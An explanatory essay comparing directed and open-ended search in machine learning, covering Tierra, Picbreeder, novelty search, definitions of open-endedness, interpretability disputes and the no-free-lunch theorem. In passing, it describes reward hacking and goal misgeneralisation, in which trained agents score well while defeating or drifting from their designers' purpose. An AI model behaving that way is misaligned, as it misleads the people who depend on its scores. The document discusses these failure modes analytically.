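# Open-ended and directed search in machine learning: how objectives and incentives shape what is found

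## What a search rewards and what its designer wants

Most machine learning is a form of search. A program generates candidates (neural networks, robot controllers, pieces of code), scores each one, and uses the scores to decide what to generate next. In a directed search, the score measures how close a candidate comes to a goal the designer stated. In an open-ended search, it measures something else, such as how much a candidate differs from earlier ones or whether it survives in a simulated world, and the designer expects the search to eventually produce something worth having. Directed search dominates practical machine learning. Open-ended search developed in artificial life, a field whose researchers build evolving worlds inside computers, and machine learning researchers began to adopt it in the late 2010s.

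### How a search works

Suppose a program has to find the phrase "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The phrase has 28 characters, each a capital letter or a space, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰. Guessing whole strings at random would take far longer than the age of the universe. The biologist Richard Dawkins used this example in the 1980s to explain natural selection. His program copied a random string many times with occasional errors, kept the copy that most resembled the target, and repeated the process with that copy. In the run he printed, the phrase appeared at generation 43. The prog​ram succeeds because it rewards partial matches. A string with twenty correct characters is useless to someone who wants the whole phrase, but it scores better than one with nineteen, so the program keeps it and builds on it.

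The rule that assigns the score may be called an "objective function", "loss function" or "reward function". *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats these terms as roughly equivalent, except that a search minimizes a loss and maximizes a reward. Most of what follows concerns three families of search procedure, which differ in how they use scores to produce new candidates.

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula full of adjustable numbers called parameters. The procedure calculates, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it:

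$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the step size. Suppose there is a single parameter w and the loss is (w − 3)². The slope at w = 0 is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves w from 0 to 0.6. The next step moves it to 1.08, and later steps bring it closer to 3. Training a large network applies the same rule to billions of parameters at once.

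Evolutionary algorithms need only a score for each candidate, not a slope. They keep a population of candidates, make altered copies (mutation), choose the better-scoring ones as parents of the next generation (selection), and repeat. Dawkins's program is a simple case with one parent per generation.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, meaning a program that takes actions in some environment and receives a numerical reward. The reward may come long after the actions that earned it. A chess program might get +1 for a win and nothing for the forty moves before it, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of those moves to make more likely next time. (It often does so by gradient descent, so the families overlap.)

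### A translation or a bet

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) says that whether a search is directed depends on how the designer's ideal objective relates to the algorithm's explicit incentive, rather than on the search machinery. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including wishes that nobody bothers to write down. For example, someone who wants a warehouse robot also wants it not to injure the staff. The explicit incentive is the pressure that the algorithm actually applies.

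The designer of a directed search almost always turns the ideal objective directly into a score. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is a hypothesis about which "creative forces" will lead to the desired result, probably along with many others. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funds. That person sets the rules under which things get made but never specifies the product.

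Ecoffet and colleagues argue that accepting less control over a search can be worthwhile because the value of an idea is often invisible at the start. Much of the AI research community was unsure for years whether deep neural networks had any potential, and a funder who paid only for measurable progress on the benchmarks of the day might well have dropped them. The designer of an open-ended search can change the incentives and the environment, but these shape the eventual product only indirectly, and small changes may have effects that nobody can predict. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore suspect that safety is harder to achieve in open-ended search than in directed search. Their concern is reasonable, but it rests on analogies with ecosystems and economies rather than on measurements, and they call the problem relatively unstudied.

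They add a third level for searches that produce agents. An agent incentive is whatever the agent comes to pursue, which can differ from both the score that shaped the agent and what the designer wanted.

An image classifier's explicit incentive can differ from its designer's goal even when the goal seems easy to specify. The designer wants a model that labels any image correctly, but the explicit incentive, as Rudner and Toner put it, is to misclassify as few images as possible in one particular training set. That is a good proxy as long as the training set resembles the world and its labels are right. In Amazon's experimental tool for rating job applicants, the labels encoded something other than what the company wanted. Amazon wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but the tool learned from the résumés of people it had already hired, so the score rewarded resemblance to past hires.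 By that score, the model was working when it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

The gap between explicit incentive and agent incentive is harder to see in a classifier, since a program that only outputs labels does not pursue anything. The nearest equivalent to an agent incentive is the rule the network has learned. If every wolf in the training set stands on snow, a network that detects snow scores as well as one that detects wolves, and nothing in training favours the wolf detector. When the program is an agent that acts, the same ambiguity applies to its goals. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2022) describes agents that competently pursue the wrong goal even though their designers specified the reward correctly, a failure it calls goal misgeneralisation.

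The remaining gap, between the ideal objective and the agent incentive, is the one that ultimately matters. The other two gaps may add up or partly cancel. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that human desires have drifted away from the survival and reproduction that evolution rewards, and they consider much of that drift good. A designer with a crude explicit incentive might even hope that the agents will outgrow it, but hoping gives the designer no way to bring that about.

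### Tierra

The classic open-ended search is Tierra, which the biologist Ray (1991) describes in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. He built it to set off a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared. His ideal objective was growing diversity and complexity, but he refused to write a score for either, arguing that selection criteria chosen by the programmer could never be as creative as natural selection. He wanted organisms that could "invent their own fitness functions" ("fitness" is the evolutionary word for score).

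Tierra runs short programs in a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with a single ancestor, 80 instructions long, that copies itself. It finds its own beginning and end, reserves a free stretch of memory of the same length, copies itself there one instruction at a time and sets the copy running. The programs take turns using small slices of processor time. Once the memory is about 80% full, the reaper routine starts deleting programs, roughly oldest first, though those that make many errors move up the queue. The system also flips bits at random, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and, more rarely, anywhere in memory. Tierra has no code that calculates fitness, and its explicit incentive is simply that programs which leave more copies before the reaper deletes them become more common.

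Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes the parasites that evolved from Tierra's ancestor program, and what evolved in response to them. Flipping one particular bit in the ancestor makes it misjudge its own length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lack the copying routine and can't reproduce alone. But Tierra only stops programs from writing over one another and lets them execute each other's code, so the short offspring can run a neighbour's copying routine. These parasites typically emerged within the first few million executed instructions. Programs of 79 instructions with some resistance to them came to dominate, and then a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could get past the resistance. Hyper-parasites also evolved, which capture a parasite's processor and make it copy them instead. They were followed by programs that can reproduce only next to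 similar programs, and then by 27-instruction cheaters that insert themselves between these cooperating neighbours. The whole sequence took about a billion instructions. Ray originally wrote the ancestor to debug the simulator and designed none of these behaviours into it.

Which programs succeed in Ray's system depends heavily on how much processor time they get for their length. If every program gets the same amount, short programs have the advantage and small parasites multiply. If processor time grows faster than length, long programs win, and in one such run they passed 23,000 instructions. Ray could also make the rule neutral to size. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of the organisms in a size-neutral run and found that they got longer without getting more complex. This was a single run with one way of measuring complexity, and Ray did find at least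 one ingenious product of a long run, a copying loop that saves overhead by moving three instructions per pass. Still, it is a clear example of the gap between ideal objective and explicit incentive, because survival and copying produced plenty of variety but, in Standish's run, none of the growth in complexity that Ray also wanted.

Tierran programs do not learn during their lives, so what their code does counts as an agent incentive only in a loose sense. Selection favoured that code because it reproduced, but the same code can fail to reproduce in other surroundings. A 45-instruction parasite cannot reproduce when it is alone in memory, because its behaviour only works with the right neighbours. A parasite that meets a hyper-parasite keeps running, but uses its processor time to copy the hyper-parasite instead of itself.

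### A test for the output

The distinction so far concerns what a search rewards. It does not settle whether a given search really keeps coming up with new things, and researchers have proposed many definitions of that. One that machine learning researchers have taken up comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. It looks only at the output. A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which might be programs, designs or successive versions of an agent. An observer watches and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing only the first t, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold. The first is novelty:

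$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment t and pick any later artifact. Somewhere beyond it there is another that the frozen observer would find still harder to predict. The second condition is learnability:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

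Now hold the artifact fixed and let the observer see more of the history. The prediction has to improve.

A toy case makes the two conditions easier to tell apart. A point moves one step left or right at each tick, depending on a fair coin toss, and an observer who last saw it at time t predicts its position at time T. The best prediction is the last position seen, and the expected squared error is exactly T − t.

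| Artifacts seen | Error for artifact 4 | Error for artifact 5 | Error for artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Novelty means that the errors rise along each row, and learnability means that they fall down each column.

Television noise fails the test of novelty. If every frame is an independent draw from the same random distribution, a frozen observer finds frame 1,000 no harder to predict than frame 10. The observer can learn the distribution, but after that only chance remains. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that someone keeps switching to new, arbitrary kinds of noise. Each switch may bring a surprise, but this television fails the test of learnability because seeing earlier kinds of noise doesn't help the observer predict the next. Their example that passes both tests is a research laboratory whose papers a student reads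 in order. Someone who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading each paper helps with the next.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in a Go program, and an average player would eventually stop learning from it because its moves had become too strange to follow. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best at Go, as open-ended for expert players, because they learn from its successive versions and later versions still beat them. Judging a system by its output can therefore give a different answer from judging it by its reward. AlphaGo's training directly rewards the goal, winning, while Tierra's incentive is indirect and its novelty may run out. From here on, "open-ended search" refers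 to the reward, and whether the output stays novel is a separate question.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to this definition because an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. The coin-tossing point supports their objection, since it meets both conditions and nobody would call it inventive. Hughes and colleagues partly address this by letting the observer's choice of error measure determine what counts as interesting. That is fair, but the definition then depends mostly on the error measure, which the observer has to fix before seeing the system. *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies open-endedness in worlds populated by language models, finds the same difficulty in most definitions, because researchers must choose in advance which features to track, while an open-ended system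 produces novelty in features that nobody fully anticipated.

Zhu and Van Roy put reward back into the definition. They ask how much information about its environment an agent needs in order to earn a given average reward ρ:

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A)$$

Here θ is the unknown state of the environment, A is the agent's choice of action, r̄ is the average reward for that action, and I measures how much the choice reflects knowledge of θ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that this quantity, averaged over time, grows in proportion to the time spent. A row of 1,000 slot machines is not open-ended, because identifying the best machine takes at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, nats of information, and after that the agent has nothing useful left to learn. So far the analysis covers only simple choice problems of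 this sort.

### Between the two kinds

Few real systems are fully directed or fully open-ended. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, treat open-endedness as a matter of degree. They put the conventional evolutionary algorithm at the directed end. If it scores walking speed, it discards a precursor to wings that does not help with walking. Novelty search, which rewards only difference, lies well towards the open-ended end, and other methods reward both difference and quality. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place current systems, including language-model agents with lasting memory, on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents. Systems also differ in how long they remain open-ended. AdA, an agent that learns from a huge pool of simulated tasks, stops surprising human observers after roughly a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues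 call it finitely open-ended.

A goal can also determine when a search ends without affecting what it rewards. For example, a program might evolve robots in a maze, where a robot earns offspring only by ending up somewhere no earlier robot has been. After every trial, the program checks whether the robot has reached the exit and stops if it has, but getting closer to the exit earns nothing. Such a search can be arbitrarily exploratory until it succeeds, but it need not produce anything afterwards. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about a hypothetical algorithm for building general AI whose objective is to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation.

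Whether rewarding novelty helps a search reach a particular goal depends on the space being searched. A maze has a limited number of places to reach, so a robot that keeps reaching new ones will probably find the exit. The target phrase in Dawkins's weasel program is one of about 10⁴⁰ possible strings. Almost all of them would be new to the program, so rewarding only novelty would not guide it toward the phrase.

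## Deciding whether to aim at the goal directly

Designers who want a particular result usually start by rewarding progress towards it. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) accept that this works for modest goals but argue that it tends to fail for ambitious ones. They write that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves". Some steps in their argument are much better supported than others.

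### The argument against aiming

The first premise is that an objective rewards resemblance to the goal, which for a directed search is close to true by definition. The second premise is empirical. A hard goal has stepping stones, which are intermediate results from which a search can go on to reach it, and Lehman and Stanley hold that these often look nothing like the goal. Humans descend from flatworms, for example, but nobody selecting for human abilities would have picked a flatworm. If both premises hold, a search that keeps only its best-scoring candidates will throw away some of the ones it needs. An objective is deceptive when improving the score leads the search away from the goal. (The term has nothing to do with lying.)

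Suppose, for example, that a program scores a Rubik's Cube by how many of its 54 stickers are in the right place. A cube that is one quarter-turn from being solved has 12 stickers wrong. A cube with two edge pieces flipped has only four wrong, so it scores better, but it takes many more turns to solve. The score accurately measures how closely a cube resembles a solved one, but the search should be guided by how many moves are left.

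Lehman and Stanley also claim that the gap between the two quantities widens as goals become more ambitious, because an ambitious goal takes more steps to reach and the designer knows less about those steps. This premise is also empirical, and the evidence for it is thinner. In their test on 360 random mazes, success fell as the route got longer for novelty search as well as for directed search.

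The argument for dropping the objective also depends on the empirical claim that some other search would keep the right stepping stones more often. Lehman and Stanley do not promise this for any particular goal. They suggest that there may be a trade-off between pursuing a specific goal that is not too ambitious and discovering many interesting things that nobody chose in advance.

The argument also relies on too broad a definition of deception. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the objective in a reasonable time, and they treat this as equivalent to the score leading the search into dead ends. But a search can fail for other reasons, such as a network that is too small or a run that is too short. If every failure counts as deception, the claim that ambitious objectives are deceptive means little more than that they are hard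 to reach.

Stanley and Lehman made the case to general readers in a 2015 book. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, FoAM's reading notes on the book, quotes many of its examples from the history of technology. Early computers depended on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for other purposes. The Wright brothers needed an engine, and the inventors of the engine had not been thinking about aeroplanes. Microwave ovens came from radar equipment, after Percy Spencer noticed that a magnetron had melted the chocolate bar in his pocket.

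These examples show well that stepping stones may not resemble the goal, but they are weaker evidence against having a goal, because the Wright brothers were certainly trying to fly. The book allows for such cases by conceding that objectives make sense when they are only one stepping stone away. But stepping stones are hard to count in advance, and if every goal that somebody reached directly is judged afterward to have been nearby, no evidence could count against the theory. A fair test needs a goal that people agreed was very hard before anyone reached it.

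### Re-evolving the Picbreeder images

Much of the experimental case comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, selected one or more, and then chose again from their mutated offspring. Visitors could publish pictures they liked for others to breed further. Individual visitors sometimes had a goal in mind, but no overall goal guided the breeding across the site.

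Each picture came from its own small neural network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The program gives the network the x and y coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and the network returns the shade of that point. Repeating this for every point draws the picture. The units in the network compute simple functions, such as sines and bell curves, and pass their results to one another. A bell curve has the same value at x and −x, so a pattern built on it can be symmetrical without the network encoding each side separately. A sine produces repetition. The networks start with about five connections, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT changes the connection strengths and occasionally adds units and connections.

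One of the site's best-known pictures, a skull, emerged after 74 generations from ancestors that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The visitors who selected those ancestors liked them for their own sake and were not looking for a skull.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used six Picbreeder images as targets. They kept the type of network and the NEAT software, but replaced the human visitor with a score for similarity to the target. They used a population of 150 instead of 15 and made 20 attempts at each target, with up to 30,000 generations per attempt.

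Their score compares the shade of every pixel in a 128 × 128 image, and the differences between neighbouring pixels, with those of the target. If a feature has value c in the candidate and t in the target, the mismatch is

$$d(c,t) = 1 - e^{-5|c-t|}$$

The program averages d over all features to get an error, and the score is 1 minus the square of that error. A run counted as a success if it scored above 0.75. To check that the score could guide a search, Woolley and Stanley first gave NEAT the correct wiring for the easiest target and had it find only the five connection strengths. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations.

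NEAT did much worse when it also had to find the network's wiring. The table compares each original Picbreeder image with its copies, and the figures for the copies are averages over the successful runs.

| Target | Generations, original | Generations, copies | Functions, original | Functions, copies | Connections, original | Connections, copies | Successful runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
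| Simple | 1 | 3,774 | 6 | 19.5 | 5 | 23.4 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 20.3 | 7 | 26.4 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 4,840 | 10 | 18 | 16 | 24 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | none | 9 | none | 12 | none | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | none | 25 | none | 75 | none | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | none | 23 | none | 57 | none | 0 |

Woolley and Stanley attribute both the failures and the bloated successes to the path the search had to take. In the original ancestry of the Eye, the first seven or so generations look nothing like an eye, so a search that scored images by resemblance would have rejected them. The one run that recovered the Eye went through images that each looked slightly more like it. Each improvement added structure to fix one part of the picture, and the result was a patchwork. For the Simple and Crescent targets, the copies had roughly two to four times as much structure as the originals.

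### How much follows from the failures

The two searches differed in who did the selecting as well as in whether they had a goal. On Picbreeder, people did the selecting, and people recognise faces, like symmetry and can see promise in a half-formed shape. Woolley and Stanley answer that visitors who wanted a particular picture often found the site frustrating, and that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the Skull again from scratch. This is a good reply to the claim that human insight is enough to reach a chosen target, but it does not show that a search without a target would do well without people.

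Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder for *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replacing the people who chose images with vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. The models got a short description of the system and no goal. Earle and colleagues think the human collection is more evocative and more diverse, and that humans took bigger leaps between published images. On a measure of how well each collection depicts 1,824 kinds of object, the models scored 0.087 with default settings, against 0.080 for a random baseline. For visual variety, the models scored 0.614 and the baseline 0.612. Giving the models many different personalities raised their scores to at most 0.089 for depicting objects and 0.665 for visual variety.

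The measures use other AI models to score similarity, and they may miss much of what makes a picture interesting. Still, by these measures, this search without an overall goal did only slightly better than chance, so the visitors' judgement probably accounts for a good part of what Picbreeder achieved.

The choice of targets is a more serious problem. Woolley and Stanley picked images that Picbreeder had already found, so their experiment doesn't show that Picbreeder would find the same images again. The missing control is a second Picbreeder with new visitors, who would almost certainly never arrive at the Skull. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the Skull appeared only once, and say the real result is that Picbreeder steadily produces interesting images of all kinds. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment compares two searches with different aims, and a designer who needs a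 skull in particular has no reason to expect one from either.

Picking targets afterwards also makes the open-ended search look cheaper than it was. The Skull's ancestry covers 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 images, while a single failed run evaluated 4.5 million. But nobody could have known which ancestry would lead to a skull. The records that Earle and colleagues used contain 9,758 published images, and people's sessions averaged slightly more than 20 generations. That makes about three million images that visitors looked at over the life of the site, so the site's whole search was about as large as one automated run. (The automated search had 20 runs at each target, though, and still never found the Skull.)

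Woolley and Stanley also used only one measure of similarity, and it barely distinguishes a half-wrong pixel from a completely wrong one. The penalty is 0.39 for a mismatch of 0.1 in a feature, 0.92 for a mismatch of 0.5 and 0.99 for a mismatch of 1. The measure therefore gives little guidance to a search that starts far from the target. They reply that a better measure would make things worse, because it would penalise ancestors that don't look like the target even more.

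The sizes of the networks suggest another possible cause. The final networks that Woolley and Stanley print, from ten runs per target, have 12 to 27 functions and 15 to 34 connections, whatever the target. The original Skull has 57 connections and the original Butterfly has 75. So the networks were too big for the simple targets and had far fewer connections than the originals of the hard ones. The objective may have caused this by blocking useful additions, but the algorithm's settings may also have contributed. For instance, Woolley and Stanley's version of NEAT divided the population into species, while Picbreeder's did not.

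The strongest evidence against blaming the objective alone came fourteen years later. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Stanley and Lehman, trained networks to draw the Skull by gradient descent, with squared pixel error as the loss. They rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed, replaced its connection strengths with random ones, and trained it for 100,000 steps. The resulting image looks identical to the original. Layered networks built from a single standard type of unit also learned the image.

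So a search scored on resemblance to the Skull can find it. However, when Kumar and colleagues ran gradient descent on the evolved network's original, sparser wiring, it got stuck in all three attempts. Whether an objective is deceptive depends on what the search can change and how it moves, as well as on the objective. Lehman and Stanley's explanation, which blames the objective function itself, is therefore too simple. A designer whose directed search is stuck can try a different network or algorithm before giving up on the goal.

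### The same picture from two networks

Kumar and colleagues were more interested in how a network trained by gradient descent draws the Skull than in whether it can. In a CPPN, each unit's output over all the points is a picture, so a researcher can look at every stage of the computation. The evolved network uses only 24 distinct patterns. Left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and different units handle the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the patterns are irregular and the skull becomes symmetrical only at the output, after 12 layers.

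They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled because things that ought to vary independently affect one another. The ideal opposite, a unified factored representation, has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps independent features from affecting one another. They compare the fractured kind to a program full of copied and pasted code, and the unified kind to a program that defines each function once.

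To see whether this matters, Kumar and colleagues varied one connection strength at a time through a range of values and redrew the image. In the evolved Skull, one connection controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. In an evolved apple, a single connection swings the stem from side to side. In the gradient-trained copies, such changes mostly produce meaningless distortions. A layer's information need not line up with its individual units, so the trained network might be just as orderly when described mathematically in another way. To check this, they repeated the test by changing connection strengths in random combinations, and the difference remained.

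Two networks can therefore have the same loss but differ greatly in how easily someone could adapt them. This difference doesn't matter if the designer only wants this one skull, but it could matter a lot if the skull is meant to be a stepping stone to other faces.

Kumar and colleagues examined three images in detail and chose example changes that show each method at its best, although they published the full set. They do not claim that Picbreeder is a better way to train networks, or that every use of gradient descent has this problem. They also cannot tell which feature of Picbreeder produced the tidier networks. It might be the absence of a fixed goal, NEAT's use of small starting networks, or people's taste for symmetry. Picbreeder also probably favored networks that were easy to vary, which gradient training did not reward. Visitors saw mutated versions of a picture before choosing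 what to breed next, so a network whose mutations all looked broken would probably have had few descendants.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large language models is more indirect. When they asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it answered 9 every time, but when they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it incorrectly answered 10 every time. This suggests that GPT-3 has separate mechanisms for what should be one skill. GPT-4 does not make this mistake, which they say could mean either that the mechanisms merged or that more training hid the fact that they were still separate.

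### Later tests of the fractured representation

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a group that again includes Lehman and Stanley, repeated the result with the Butterfly and then looked for a way to fix it without giving up the target. They train a second network alongside the first. It tries to compress the activity of the first network's units and then reconstruct it, which is easier if the activity is regular. The first network's loss becomes

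$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

where the first term measures how badly it draws the Butterfly, the second measures how badly the compressor reconstructs its activity, and λ sets how much the second term counts. To keep the compressor from simply adapting to messy activity, Sheppard and colleagues update it only on the parts it already reconstructs well.

The resulting networks draw the Butterfly with noticeably more symmetrical internal patterns. Results vary with the random starting point, and the successful examples draw the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Since the researchers judged the patterns by eye, they also ran a test with a measurable result. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of the 9,312 possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97. Such networks often memorise the training problems long before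 they can solve the rest. With a standard method for discouraging large weights, the network took a median of 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Adding the best version of the compressor cut this to 8,000. Without the standard method, the compressor cut it from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, though two of the eight runs failed.

If these results hold up on larger problems, they weaken the case for abandoning objectives. Kumar and colleagues had wondered whether orderly networks require an open-ended search, but Sheppard and colleagues got closer to such networks with a fixed target and an extra loss term. The wiring also seems to matter, since *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that clean, reusable features appear only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. That paper uses Picbreeder networks as its standard of tidiness.

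Other researchers doubt that large trained networks are as disorderly as people have assumed. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. Part of the evidence comes from an old image-recognition network. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in its last layer. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of that layer easy to interpret.

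A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. The reaction has been mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text they process. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family), but the number they need rises about twentyfold.

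This dispute concerns only the entanglement half of the hypothesis. If most neurons have one main job, large networks are less entangled than Kumar and colleagues feared, but they could still be fractured. A network might have one set of interpretable neurons for adding up pencils and another for adding up geese, and inspecting single neurons would reveal no problem with either set. To test for fracture, researchers would have to check whether a model uses the same mechanism wherever the same skill applies.

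### The case for aiming at the goal

Directed search lets the designer tell whether the search is making progress, compare two methods on the same scale, and stop when the goal is reached. It can go wrong through reward hacking, where a candidate scores well in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, but improving the score is a better first response than abandoning it.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and three colleagues make a much bolder proposal, that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. A squirrel that maximises food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. The designer of an artificial agent would not need to list such abilities or reward them separately, since each helps earn the one reward. Silver and colleagues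 point to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess from the rules and a reward for winning, and developed strategies that the reward did not specify.

This directly challenges Lehman and Stanley, although the two positions partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues claim that a good enough learner would acquire the abilities, but they do not guarantee how long it would take. Lehman and Stanley worry that an ability might earn plenty of reward once complete but none when half-built, in which case following the reward would not lead a learner to start developing it. AlphaZero may have avoided this problem partly because it played against itself, so its opponents improved at the same rate as it did.

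Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians regarded it as extraordinarily hard long before anyone proved it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop a language for computer-checked proofs and its library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Claude had set out to prove the hypothesis, so it would be very hard to maintain that nobody reaches the most ambitious goals by aiming at them.

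OpenAI's work from October 2026 gives a rough idea of how often aiming directly at a goal succeeds, which a single success cannot show. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematical problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch reported that the manuscripts the company posted contained solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Most of the attempts failed, but 372 is a remarkable number for simply stating each problem and asking for an answer.

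A defender of open-ended search can reply that these proofs build on mathematics that people developed for other ends. Riemann needed the existing theory of functions of complex numbers to state his hypothesis. Fermat's Last Theorem is a better example. Fermat wrote it down in the 1630s, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s using elliptic curves and modular forms. Mathematicians had studied both for other reasons and noticed their connection to Fermat's problem only in the 1980s. Claude and the OpenAI model learned from a literature written by people with thousands of different aims, so other people's open-ended search had already produced many of the stepping stones.

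The first premise of Lehman and Stanley's argument also fits these cases badly. A proof checker gives no credit to an argument that only resembles a proof, so the final test produces no partial scores that could mislead the search. Guidance on which lemma to try next has to come from elsewhere, and a language model gets much of it from training on that literature.

I find this reply convincing as history, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the book does.

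Open-ended work may have to come first, with directed search taking over once enough stepping stones exist. A designer therefore has to judge whether the stepping stones needed for the goal are already available to the search or to the model that guides it.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem settles

Lehman and Stanley support their case with a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1995. It compares any two search procedures, a₁ and a₂, that never test the same candidate twice:

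$$\sum_f P(s_1,\dots,s_m \mid f,a_1) = \sum_f P(s_1,\dots,s_m \mid f,a_2)$$

Here f assigns a score to each candidate, the sum runs over every possible f, and s₁ to sₘ are the scores from the procedure's first m tests. The two sides are equal, so no procedure does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

To see why, suppose there are three candidates, each either good or bad, which makes eight possible assignments. Whichever candidate a procedure tests first is good in four of them. In the other four, whichever candidate it tests second is good in two. Choosing the order cleverly cannot help, because the results so far give no information about the untested candidates.

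Lehman and Stanley use the theorem to argue that no search method is immune to deception on every problem, and it does show this. They then say that it becomes important to consider searches without a fixed objective, but the theorem doesn't support that step, because it applies equally to novelty search. Averaged over every possible location of the goal, a search that ignores the goal is no better than one that pursues it.

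Real problems also don't resemble a random draw from all possible ones. In Dawkins's weasel program, changing one letter changes the score by at most one, so a good string has good neighbours. If the scores were shuffled at random among the 10⁴⁰ strings, the program would do no better than guessing. Nearly all the assignments of scores that the no free lunch theorem averages over are like the shuffled version. Whether a directed search will work depends on how the scores are arranged in the problem at hand, so the designer has to examine that problem to find out.

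### Checks before choosing

The most informative check compares the score with the true distance to the goal, meaning the number of changes the search still has to make. Researchers in evolutionary computation call the result the fitness-distance correlation:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(s,d)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_d}$$

where s is a candidate's score, d is its distance from the goal, and the σs are their standard deviations. In the weasel program, every wrong letter lowers the score by one and takes one change to fix, so r is exactly −1. A value near zero means that the score gives little guidance, and a positive value means that better-scoring candidates tend to be further away.

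Nobody knows the distance to a goal that nobody has reached, but a designer can use a smaller version of the problem that already has a solution, or start from a solved state and work backwards, as one can by scrambling a Rubik's Cube. Records of earlier successes are useful too. For example, one could score all 74 generations in the ancestry of the Skull and check whether each ancestor would have beaten its siblings. This test is stricter than the correlation, which can be strong even if a single essential ancestor scores so badly that the search would discard it.

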